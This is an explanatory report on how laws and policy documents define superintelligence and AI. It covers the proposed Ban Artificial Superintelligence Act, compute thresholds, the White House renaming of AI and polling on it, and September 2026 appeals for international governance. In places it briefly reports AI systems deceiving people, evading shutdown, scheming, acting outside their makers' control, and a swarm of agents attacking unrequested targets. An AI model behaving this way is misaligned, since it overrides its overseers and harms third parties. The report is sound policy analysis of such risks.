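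The name could matter for these measures if Congress turned them into law. The accord says it may in time "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A bill that applied the four layers to "frontier models" would have to define that term and could ignore the renaming. If it instead applied them to "Super Intelligence" under the present definition, the bank with the loan program would have to hire an independent auditor and set up a board committee. If the bill used the researchers' meaning, OpenAI would not have to do either.

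## What would a law restricting superintelligence cover?

A law restricting superintelligence would cover whatever its definition describes, which may be broader or narrower than what researchers mean by the word. The leading American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026. It would prohibit superintelligence permanently and halt work on a much larger group of models, including some that people already use. The European Union and several US states regulate powerful models without mentioning superintelligence, mostly by counting the operations used to train them.

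### What a legal definition has to do

Legal definitions have to meet demands that scientific ones can ignore. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derives six of them from EU and US law and from good drafting practice:

- The definition should not be over-inclusive, which means catching cases that the law has no reason to regulate.
- It should not be under-inclusive, which means missing cases that the law ought to reach.
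- It should be precise enough to show clearly whether a given case falls inside it.
- People without expert knowledge should be able to understand it, at least in principle.
- Officials and courts should be able to apply it with little effort, using information they normally have.
- It should be flexible enough to survive technical progress.

Precision matters most for a ban. An American court can strike down a statute if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess what it forbids, and judges are strictest about this when the penalty is prison.

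Schuett checked existing definitions of AI against the list, and they did badly. Many are over-inclusive because they cover harmless game-playing programs. Some are also under-inclusive. If AI means a system that achieves its goals, a self-driving car that cannot recognise pedestrians is not AI, although it plainly needs regulating. Definitions that refer to human intelligence are vague because nobody agrees on what human intelligence is. Courts regularly deal with vague words, but Schuett argues that "AI" is vaguer than most, and that leaving the definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem.

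He recommends that lawmakers drop the term and name the source of the risk, which may be how developers build a system, what people use it for, or what it can do. Combining these works best. A law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (training on labelled examples) leaves little doubt about what it covers.

This is harder to do for AGI, and the same difficulty applies to superintelligence. The feature that matters is generality, which Schuett doubts can be defined precisely enough. He suggests regulating capabilities that could lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defines as an agent's ability to "iteratively improve its own performance". But that definition arguably also covers an email spam filter that retrains itself every night on the messages users report as junk.

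### How researchers and policy documents define AI

Policy documents seem to rely on comparisons with humans more than researchers do. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) compared the two using surveys and published documents.

In the first survey, 98 AI researchers judged whether six technologies were based on AI. Most counted Apple's assistant Siri (93 per cent), licence-plate readers (80 per cent) and software that compares police booking photographs (74 per cent). Only 11 per cent counted an infrared camera, and nobody counted binoculars. The researchers were split on the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which 60 per cent counted. People can evidently agree on which machines are AI without agreeing on a definition.

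Eighteen of the researchers also wrote definitions, and 72 per cent of these described what a system does, such as pursuing a goal or following rules of inference, without comparing it with a person. In a second survey, 86 researchers chose between four ready-made definitions, and 65 per cent preferred one of this functional kind. The team then examined 40 documents on AI policy and ethics published by governments, companies and non-profits between 2017 and 2019. In these documents, 57 per cent of the definitions compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

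Eighteen definitions is a small sample, and the two people who classified them initially agreed on only 56 per cent. However, a cruder check supported the same conclusion. The word "human" appeared in 28 per cent of the researchers' definitions and 62 per cent of those in the documents. The study also predates ChatGPT, and it provides less evidence about legislators than its title suggests because companies and campaigners wrote many of the documents.

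Krafft and colleagues worry that definitions based on human abilities draw attention to hypothetical machines and away from software that already makes decisions about people. They recommend a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the US definition in section 9401(3) repeats almost word for word. Trump's September order therefore used a name that invites comparison with humans but gave it the kind of functional definition that most researchers in the study preferred.

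### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A system counts as artificial superintelligence under the bill if it meets either a performance test or a danger test. Sanders and Casar changed the performance test in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, covers any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. This describes AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that it also describes the chatbots of 2026. By 23 September the sponsors had raised the threshold. Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to an AI that "exceeds" human performance and capabilities across "most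 domains".

The later wording is closer to the research definitions, but it sets no minimum margin and does not specify which humans the system has to outperform. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a system to exceed humans "greatly" in virtually all domains. Under the bill, a system slightly better than people in 60 per cent of domains would be illegal, though measuring that share would require a list of domains.

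The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* describes a proposal to measure AGI against a well-educated adult, using tests adapted from human psychology in ten areas of cognition to produce a score from 0 to 100 per cent. A court could use a similar test, but the newsletter also reports that current models perform very unevenly across these areas. If a model beat the adult in six areas and did very badly in the other four, a judge would have to decide whether Congress meant to ban it.

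The danger test covers systems able to destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government". It involves no comparison with human intelligence, so a narrow system that excelled at designing pathogens might meet it. The test would be hard to apply because nobody can run an experiment to confirm that a system has this ability. Inspectors would have to infer the overall danger from smaller tests, such as whether a model can break into computers or evade a shutdown command.

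The pause depends on neither test. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (further train) such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. Taken literally, this would stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw. The pause also has no fixed end, so a president who disliked the department could prolong it by not hiring anyone.

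Once the rules existed, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It would work with the State Department to seek international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere.

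People who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and The Standard also mentions a ten-year ban from working in the AI industry. For companies, the sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Unlike someone building a nuclear weapon, though, a developer might not know what they were building if their model unexpectedly crossed the performance line during training. Whether they were punished would depend largely on what a court considered reckless.

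Neither bill has become law. The Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Commerce Committee, and the House version, H.R. 10538, went to the Oversight Committee. The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described the proposal as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, then called for a pause, regulation and a ban. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs, and Trump could veto any bill the new Congress passes.

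### Would the bill ban systems already in use?

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This objection is stronger against some parts of the bill than others.

It applies best to what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. The sponsors warn in their press release that existing models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI. The two lists overlap a good deal. Deception is especially broad, since almost any chatbot can bluff at poker or play a character who lies.

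Some of this breadth is intentional. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons or building new AI in place of human researchers. If lawmakers want to stop existing systems from doing these things, it is appropriate for the definition to cover them. In Schuett's terms, a definition is over-inclusive only relative to the law's aim. A ban on helping to design nerve agents fits that aim fairly well, but a ban on being able to deceive people also covers a lot of harmless software.

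The objection is much weaker against the prohibition on superintelligence itself, at least in the version of 23 September, because Genewein and colleagues judge today's models too narrow to count even as AGI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, opposes a permanent ban that the United States adopts alone. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. He has wanted an AI agency since at least 2023, when he told the Senate so. He was writing on the day of the announcement, about the lower "match or exceed" standard. A future Congress could repeal even a "permanent" ban.

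### A bill to test superintelligence and a statement to prohibit it

Two proposals from autumn 2025 also use the word "superintelligence". Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which would require government testing of the most capable models. According to CongressDocket, a website that summarises bills, the threshold is more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times that of the Sanders and Casar pause. The secretary of energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

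The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an evaluation programme, according to the copy on Congress.wiki. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, and nobody could deploy a covered system without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation, or at least $365 million over a year. This would hurt a start-up badly, but a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could pay it and carry on.

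The Risk Evaluation Act defines artificial superintelligence to include long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. The Ban Act's performance test does not mention autonomy, so it would outlaw an extremely capable system that only answered questions, even though that system might not count as superintelligence under the Risk Evaluation Act. The definition matters less in the Risk Evaluation Act because the duty to submit to testing depends on the number of operations. Hawley and Blumenthal want to find out what such systems do before Congress decides how to control them. The harms they list include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", all of which could come from systems well short of superintelligence.

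The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement, which has no legal force, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The accompanying text describes superintelligence as systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

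The statement sets a much higher bar for superintelligence than the Ban Act does. Someone could sign the statement and still oppose the bill, because the bill would cover systems that merely exceed ordinary human performance in most domains, and its prohibition has no conditions for ending. But the statement doesn't specify who would check, at what stage of development, or what would happen to a company that went ahead, all of which an enforceable prohibition needs.

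### Laws that avoid the word

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies the term "systemic risk" to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, based on factors such as their size and number of users, and can change the threshold as technology advances.

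In the EU, the developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU and the Ban Act use practically the same threshold for very different purposes. The developer of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would have to do testing and paperwork in Europe, but would have to stop work on the model under the American bill.

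California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, from 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold. Neither state requires a licence to train a model, and neither bases its rules on whether the model is more intelligent than a person.

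Illinois has enacted a frontier-model law, SB 315. Another bill before its General Assembly, SB 3444, offers a different way to define which models a law covers. A model qualifies if training took more than 10²⁶ operations or cost more than $100 million in computing. As computing gets cheaper, developers can use more operations without exceeding the cost threshold, but the operations threshold stays the same. The bill also describes a harm that many people would associate with loss of control, in which a model acts without meaningful human intervention and its conduct would be a crime if a human did it with intent, recklessness or negligence. This description relies on the concept of a crime, which lawyers have applied for centuries, whereas they have no experience applying the concept of superintelligence.

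Congress also has a draft of this kind, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The discussion draft, from June 2026, defines "frontier model", "large frontier developer" and "catastrophic risk", according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. Its definition of AI, in the text published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte (2026), resembles one from a 2019 defence law and includes systems "designed to think or act like a human". This differs from the definition in section 9401(3). If the draft passed unchanged, the official name Super Intelligence would refer to one statutory definition of AI while the country's main law on frontier models used another.

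### What a compute threshold catches

Compute thresholds do well on several of Schuett's requirements, precision above all. The usual approximation for a language model's training compute is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

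A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens uses

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, just below the 10²⁵ line. With 20 trillion tokens, the same model uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ and is above it. The line falls at about 16.7 trillion tokens. There is no reason to expect a sudden change in the model's abilities at that point, but under the Ban Act a developer could finish the smaller run and would have to stop the larger one. To reach the 10²⁶ line in California, a model of this size would need about 167 trillion tokens.

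The formula omits the large amount of training that developers now do after the initial run, often by having the model attempt problems and rewarding good answers, so those operations have to be added. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N should be the number in use. A developer whose model is near the threshold could therefore argue about which side it falls on, though for most models the answer would be obvious.

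The bigger problem with a fixed line is that matching a model's abilities takes less computation as algorithms improve. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, reproducing the abilities of the 1.2 × 10²⁵ model will take only 4 × 10²⁴ operations a year later. A developer who waited about two months could build an equally capable model just under the line. For a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today, the wait would be a little over two years. Slower progress would only postpone the problem.

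The Ban Act's annual adjustment could help, but to keep covering the same level of capability, the head of the department would have to cut the threshold by two thirds each year, to about 3.7 × 10²³ after three years. That threshold would also cover a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. Anyone still using the less efficient methods would need permission for a weak model.

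Keeping the threshold fixed makes it over-inclusive in a different way. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford 10²⁵ operations, including for models that are no longer near the frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably used about 2 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 would still be an "advanced" system even though its direct successors are far more capable.

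Training compute also doesn't measure capability added after training. A finished model can often give better answers if it spends longer on each question, and a company can run thousands of copies together. Neither adds to training compute. The threshold works reasonably well for choosing which models to inspect, but poorly as a definition of superintelligence. The Ban Act does not use it as one, because its permanent prohibition would apply to a dangerous system of any size.

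### Three systems under the different definitions

The table compares how the current definitions apply to a spam filter that learns from users' reports, a present-day frontier model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a hypothetical system better than all humans at nearly every cognitive task.

| System | US statutory definition of AI (now also called SI) | Ban Act: permanent prohibition | Ban Act: pause | EU compute threshold | Bostrom's superintelligence (2014) |
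|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Inside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Current frontier model | Inside | Probably outside, but open to dispute | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Hypothetical system | Inside | Inside | Inside if training took at least 10²⁵ operations | Inside if training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Inside if the margin is large |

The US definition puts all three in the same category, so it is no use for deciding what to ban. It was written to identify which software agencies' AI programmes are about, and a broad definition is sensible for that purpose.

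The frontier model is the difficult case. The pause covers it because of a number its developer knows, but whether the permanent prohibition covers it depends on judgments about human performance and danger. The ban on precursor characteristics, which the table omits, would probably cover it.

A superintelligence trained very efficiently might fall below both compute thresholds. The Ban Act would still prohibit it, and the European Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk. California's definition of a frontier model has no similar provision for systems below the threshold, so the developer could be free of the state's frontier duties while owning the most capable machine in the world. This is unlikely for the first superintelligence, which would probably take an enormous training run, but later ones could need much less compute.

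### Could the name "Super Intelligence" confuse a ban?

The White House's broad use of "Super Intelligence" should make very little difference in court. When a statute defines a term, American judges apply that definition even if everyone else uses the word differently. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that an employee who had reported suspected violations only inside his company was not a "whistleblower" under a financial law, because Congress had defined the word as someone who reports to the SEC. A prosecutor therefore could not use the Ban Act against the maker of a spam filter because the White House calls spam filters Super Intelligence, and a developer could not escape the ban by arguing that the government uses the name for everything.

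The renaming could alter a ban in one indirect way. The sponsors' definition starts from "an artificial intelligence system", so it may depend on what "artificial intelligence" means elsewhere in federal law. If Congress passed the ban and later narrowed that general definition to models above some compute threshold, the ban might not cover a superhuman system trained with less compute, even though the ban's own tests hadn't changed. The drafters could prevent this by also defining "artificial intelligence" in the ban.

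Documents that don't define the term are more likely to be misread. For example, an agency that uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI in its other paperwork might give a university a grant on the condition that it does no work on "superintelligence". The intended meaning would probably be clear from the context, but the university's lawyers would want it in writing. In speech, the two terms sound the same. Roll Call ran into the problem in its report on the ban. It wrote that Trump would call AI "superintelligence", as one word, and a few lines later explained that the term usually refers to a theoretical system beyond AGI.

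## Does the name change public opinion or political debate?

Nobody has shown that the new name has changed what Americans think of AI. No published poll or experiment seems to compare "Super Intelligence" with "AI", and most of the available polling predates Trump's order. The effect on political debate is easier to see. Two months after the order, most politicians, including Republicans, still said "AI", and people who wanted to ban superintelligence still used the word in the researchers' sense.

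### Why Trump wanted a new name

Trump objects to the word "artificial". "It makes it sound fake and it is not fake," he told the UN on 22 September, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Orwellian Effort To Force A 'Mandatory' AI Rebrand*. A week later he compared the term to "fake news", Business Today reports. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos agreed on Fox News that the word is unflattering, arguing that nobody wants an artificial sweetener, according to Salon's *Tech leaders embrace Trump's "super intelligence" as he calls critics "the enemy"* (2026).

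The name change also has a political motive. In eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, says the White House is worried that a backlash against AI and data centres could slow economic growth and give China the lead in technology. The backlash may explain the timing of the name change better than the idea for it. Trump had already told an AI summit in July 2025 that he couldn't stand the word "artificial" and wanted the name changed, according to The New Republic's *Trump Explains His Main Issue With AI*.

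NDTV Profit's *'Very Ineloquent'* reports that almost 30,000 people voted within about an hour when Trump first asked his followers for a replacement name. He soon dropped "Supreme Intelligence", which he thought was losing because of its link with the Supreme Court, according to Hindustan Times' *'Superior' or 'Extreme Intelligence'?*. "Super" beat "Superior" in another vote. Trump followers who choose to vote aren't a representative sample of the public, so the results are weak evidence of how anyone else hears the name.

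### Would the name reassure people or alarm them?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects the name to cause confusion. Mondo's *Tramp preimenovao vještačku inteligenciju*, a Bosnian news item relaying Politico, quotes his warning that "superintelligence" already had an accepted meaning in debates about advanced AI. If a bank's loan program is called Super Intelligence, people may mistake a warning that superintelligence could escape human control for one about loan software, which is easy to dismiss.

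Dubé predicts that the name will cause more alarm, arguing that if "artificial" already encourages fear, "super" is "something far more worrisome". Jason Blazakis makes a related argument in a Talking Points Memo opinion piece, *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He says the word evokes doomsday for people who think a superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and the government is now applying it to products they already use.

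Both predictions could be right about different people. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might conclude that superintelligence is nothing to fear, while someone who has never used one might conclude that chatbots are dangerous. A poll that reported only the average could then show no change, even though many people had changed their minds.

### What naming experiments have found

The closest experiment compared "artificial intelligence" with other names for decision-making software. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two online studies in which each participant saw only one name. In the first, which had 397 participants and tested ten names, people rated "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike than most of the others, less controllable than a "computer program", and more capable than an "algorithm".

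In the second study, 622 people read about a decision-maker that either assigned maintenance jobs in a factory or assessed call-centre staff. Some read about a human manager, and the rest about a system with one of six names. Overall, people thought the system fairer and trusted it more when it was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". But the effect depended on the task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of the six names for assessing staff and the worst for assigning maintenance.

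People rated "artificial intelligence" as more capable than an "algorithm", which counts against Trump's premise that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. They rated it lower on trust and fairness, but a word that suggests even more power doesn't obviously help with either.

The results apply only partly to the name "Super Intelligence", which was not among those tested. Nearly four fifths of the participants lived in the United Kingdom, and both studies predate ChatGPT. Participants also knew very little about the system beyond its name, and Langer and colleagues expect a name to matter most in that situation. Most Americans in 2026, by contrast, have heard a great deal about AI, and many have used it. Even in the experiment, the name made no significant difference when people judged whether the system could beat a human at 13 tasks, such as forecasting the weather or diagnosing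 an illness.

Trump himself brought up the other well-known case when he claimed at the UN that "global warming" became "climate change" because the planet was cooling, according to Știrile ProTV's *Trump a anunțat că SUA va redenumi oficial inteligența artificială*. The planet has been warming, but people do respond differently to the two names. In *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011) randomly assigned 2,267 American adults to a question using one term or the other. Among Republicans, 44.0 per cent accepted that global warming was real, while 60.2 per cent accepted that climate change was. Democrats barely differed, at 86.9 and 86.4 per cent, so the gap between the parties shrank from 42.9 points to 26.2.

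That is a large effect, but the questions differed in more than the name. One was about temperatures "going up" and the other about temperatures "changing", which is a weaker claim. In Mongabay's *Republicans believe in climate change but not global warming* (2011), the researchers suggest that any cold spell seems to discredit "warming" but not "change", which fits any unusual weather.

If the comparison holds for AI, the name "Super Intelligence" would work against the White House. It makes the stronger claim, as "global warming" does, and a chatbot's silly mistake could make people doubt it, as a cold spell makes people doubt global warming. The climate effect appeared only among Republicans, on an issue that already divided the parties, but views of AI do not closely follow party, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). That could change if people come to associate "Super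 Intelligence" with Trump and react to him.

### How one could test the new name

A pollster could ask half a sample about rules for "AI" and the other half about rules for "Super Intelligence". To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in support from 71 to 66 per cent, the poll would need about 1,350 people in each half, which is more than many polls include in total. Detecting an effect as large as the one among Republicans in the climate study would take only about 150 in each. A third group, told that Trump chose the name, would help separate reactions to the word from reactions to the president.

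The Census Bureau has unintentionally run a similar test. Since 19 October, its fortnightly survey has asked whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). In the first results with the new wording, 13.9 per cent of businesses said they did not know, up from 9.6 per cent (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*). The share answering "no" fell from 65.8 to 61.9 per cent, while the share answering "yes" barely changed, from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent.

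The new name probably confused some businesses, but the timing is the only evidence for this. A business gets the survey only once every twelve weeks, so the two sets of answers came from different businesses. The question is also about using AI, and a business that no longer understands it has not necessarily changed its opinion of AI.

### What Americans wanted before the renaming

Demand for stricter rules was already high. Quinnipiac University polled voters from 24 to 27 September, after the UN speech but before the order, and 71 per cent said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter safeguards on AI, according to NOWnews' *川普高調替AI改名「超級智慧」！民調僅25%挺他 法律效力也成謎*, a Taiwanese report relaying CNBC. Only 25 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 58 per cent disapproved. Tom's Hardware reports, apparently from the same poll, that 73 per cent would oppose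 an AI data centre in their neighbourhood and 79 per cent think AI safety matters more than having frontier models.

Few people want to stop AI altogether. CBS News and the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September and found that most wanted development to slow down but also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which the Bulgarian broadcaster Nova reported on 8 October, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Some of the AP-NORC interviews may have taken place after the order, but one poll can't show whether opinion changed.

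Pollsters have asked less about superintelligence itself. In September 2023 YouGov asked 1,118 American voters about it for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 63 per cent wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence, 16 per cent disagreed and 21 per cent did not know. The article also describes the question as asking about "delaying" superintelligence, a much milder aim.

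The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition, published a poll of 2,000 American adults that October. In the poll, 64 per cent said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure combines people who would accept superintelligence given enough evidence of safety and control with people who never would, so it does not show majority support for a permanent ban.

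The renaming makes such questions harder to repeat. Someone who hears "superintelligence" in a phone poll might now think of ordinary AI. The pollster would have to define the word, and any difference from the earlier results could come from the definition.

### Who has adopted the name

According to 72news.ru, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, an expert on political communication at the University of Pennsylvania, says a politician gains a very powerful tool if everyone who shapes public language adopts his vocabulary. Trump has not managed this even within his own party. The Washington Post found that only one in 12 online posts about AI by Republican politicians used the new term, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag* (2026). Almost all of those politicians had adopted "Gulf of America". Senator Ted Cruz, for example, adopted the new name for the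 gulf but still said "AI" on a podcast. This may be because politicians talk about AI far more often than the gulf, and their listeners already understand "AI".

Companies mostly use the name when dealing with the government. Elon Musk promised to rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said at a White House event that data centres should now be called super intelligence factories. Sam Altman said he would not rename OpenAI. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Politico that the name lets chief executives show loyalty to the president. An industry lobbyist quoted by eNCA expects companies to use the name with the administration because it isn't worth arguing over.

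Trump has kept pressing journalists to use the new name. On 27 October he attacked *The Wall Street Journal* for writing "artificial intelligence" and promised to ban the term in "all relevant documents, and everything else", according to Townhall's *Donald Trump Just Declared War on This Term* (2026). When he later said the SEC would make the new name mandatory, Brit Hume of Fox News replied that Trump and everyone else were free to use their own terms. Billy Binion, a reporter for *Reason*, compared Trump with the progressives the president criticises for policing language, in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. The name has therefore started an argument about free speech, which has little to do with how dangerous AI is.

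American searches for "super intelligence" roughly tripled at one point after the order and then settled down, according to TechRadar's *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*. TechRadar infers that the public "quite likes" the term, but people also look up words that puzzle or annoy them.

Press coverage gives some support to Thierer's prediction. Talking Points Memo spelled Trump's preferred term "superintelligence", as researchers do. But many reports on the renaming, including The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?*, also explained what researchers mean by the word, which introduced the older meaning to readers who may not have known it.

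### The midterm campaign and the calls for a ban

Candidates were already campaigning on AI before Trump chose the name, mostly by opposing data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that both parties were doing so in Pennsylvania. Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, and his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, each ran advertisements attacking the other's past support for data centres. In a July poll, 56 per cent of voters approved of Shapiro overall, but only 24 per cent approved of his handling of data centres.

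Democrats used the renaming to criticise Trump. Senator Mark Warner said that a new name does nothing about the risks, and that the administration was leaving the companies to regulate themselves. When asked whether his support for AI and data centres might hurt Republicans in the midterms, Trump said he only had to do the right thing. The Democrats' victory in November is not evidence that the name lost Republicans votes, since voters who oppose data centres because of their electricity bills have no reason to care what the government calls AI.

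The push to ban superintelligence also began before the renaming and continued after the election. The new name makes a ban easier for opponents to attack, because a "superintelligence ban" could now sound like a ban on all AI.

### Incidents, electricity bills and jobs

If opinion of AI shifts after September 2026, it will be hard to say how much the name contributed. Trump signed the order just after OpenAI cancelled a model release over safety concerns, and after a series of disclosures about AI systems acting outside their makers' control. Someone who became more worried that autumn might have been reacting to the incidents, the name or both. A split-sample poll, using a different name with each half of its respondents, could separate the two effects because both halves would have seen the same news.

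People's stated reasons point to practical concerns. In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 65 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their community. The most common reasons were electricity costs (72 per cent) and water use (64 per cent), according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs. In the CBS survey, people who expected job losses were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI, though this doesn't show that the fear of losing work came first.

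Opposition to data centres can also grow even if opinions of AI don't change. It rose 12 points to 61 per cent after the spring of 2026 while broader views of AI stayed stable, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. A new name could therefore make AI sound more impressive without changing local opposition to data centres.

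Safety rules may do more to reduce opposition. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about a data centre in their community. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that 57 per cent wanted to keep it out if there were no AI-specific rules, compared with 38 per cent if safety rules were attached. The institute wants such rules, and people may say yes to anything described as safe, so the true effect is probably smaller than 19 points.

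## What are the arguments for governing advanced AI internationally?

People who want international governance of advanced AI make four main arguments. AI systems can do damage in countries that had no part in building them. Countries that compete over AI have a reason to skip precautions that all of them would prefer to take. If people in one country lost control of a sufficiently capable system, other countries would be in danger too. And most governments have neither the expertise to judge these systems nor any guarantee of sharing in the benefits.

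International governance can mean anything from a hotline to a treaty, and these arguments support different forms of it. Only the arguments about competition and loss of control come close to justifying a global control scheme, which would have authority to set binding limits on AI development and check that states comply.

### The appeals of September 2026

Four appeals reached governments within twelve days. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), came on 12 September from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He asks for slower improvement in AI models and gives two reasons. One is that AI has been helping to build its successors since about the summer, and progress has sped up sharply. The other is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the company Hugging Face.

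Amodei wants AI companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic has promised to do so whatever its rivals decide. He also wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would take the time to make each model safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023 he saw little point in slowing down, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

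On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

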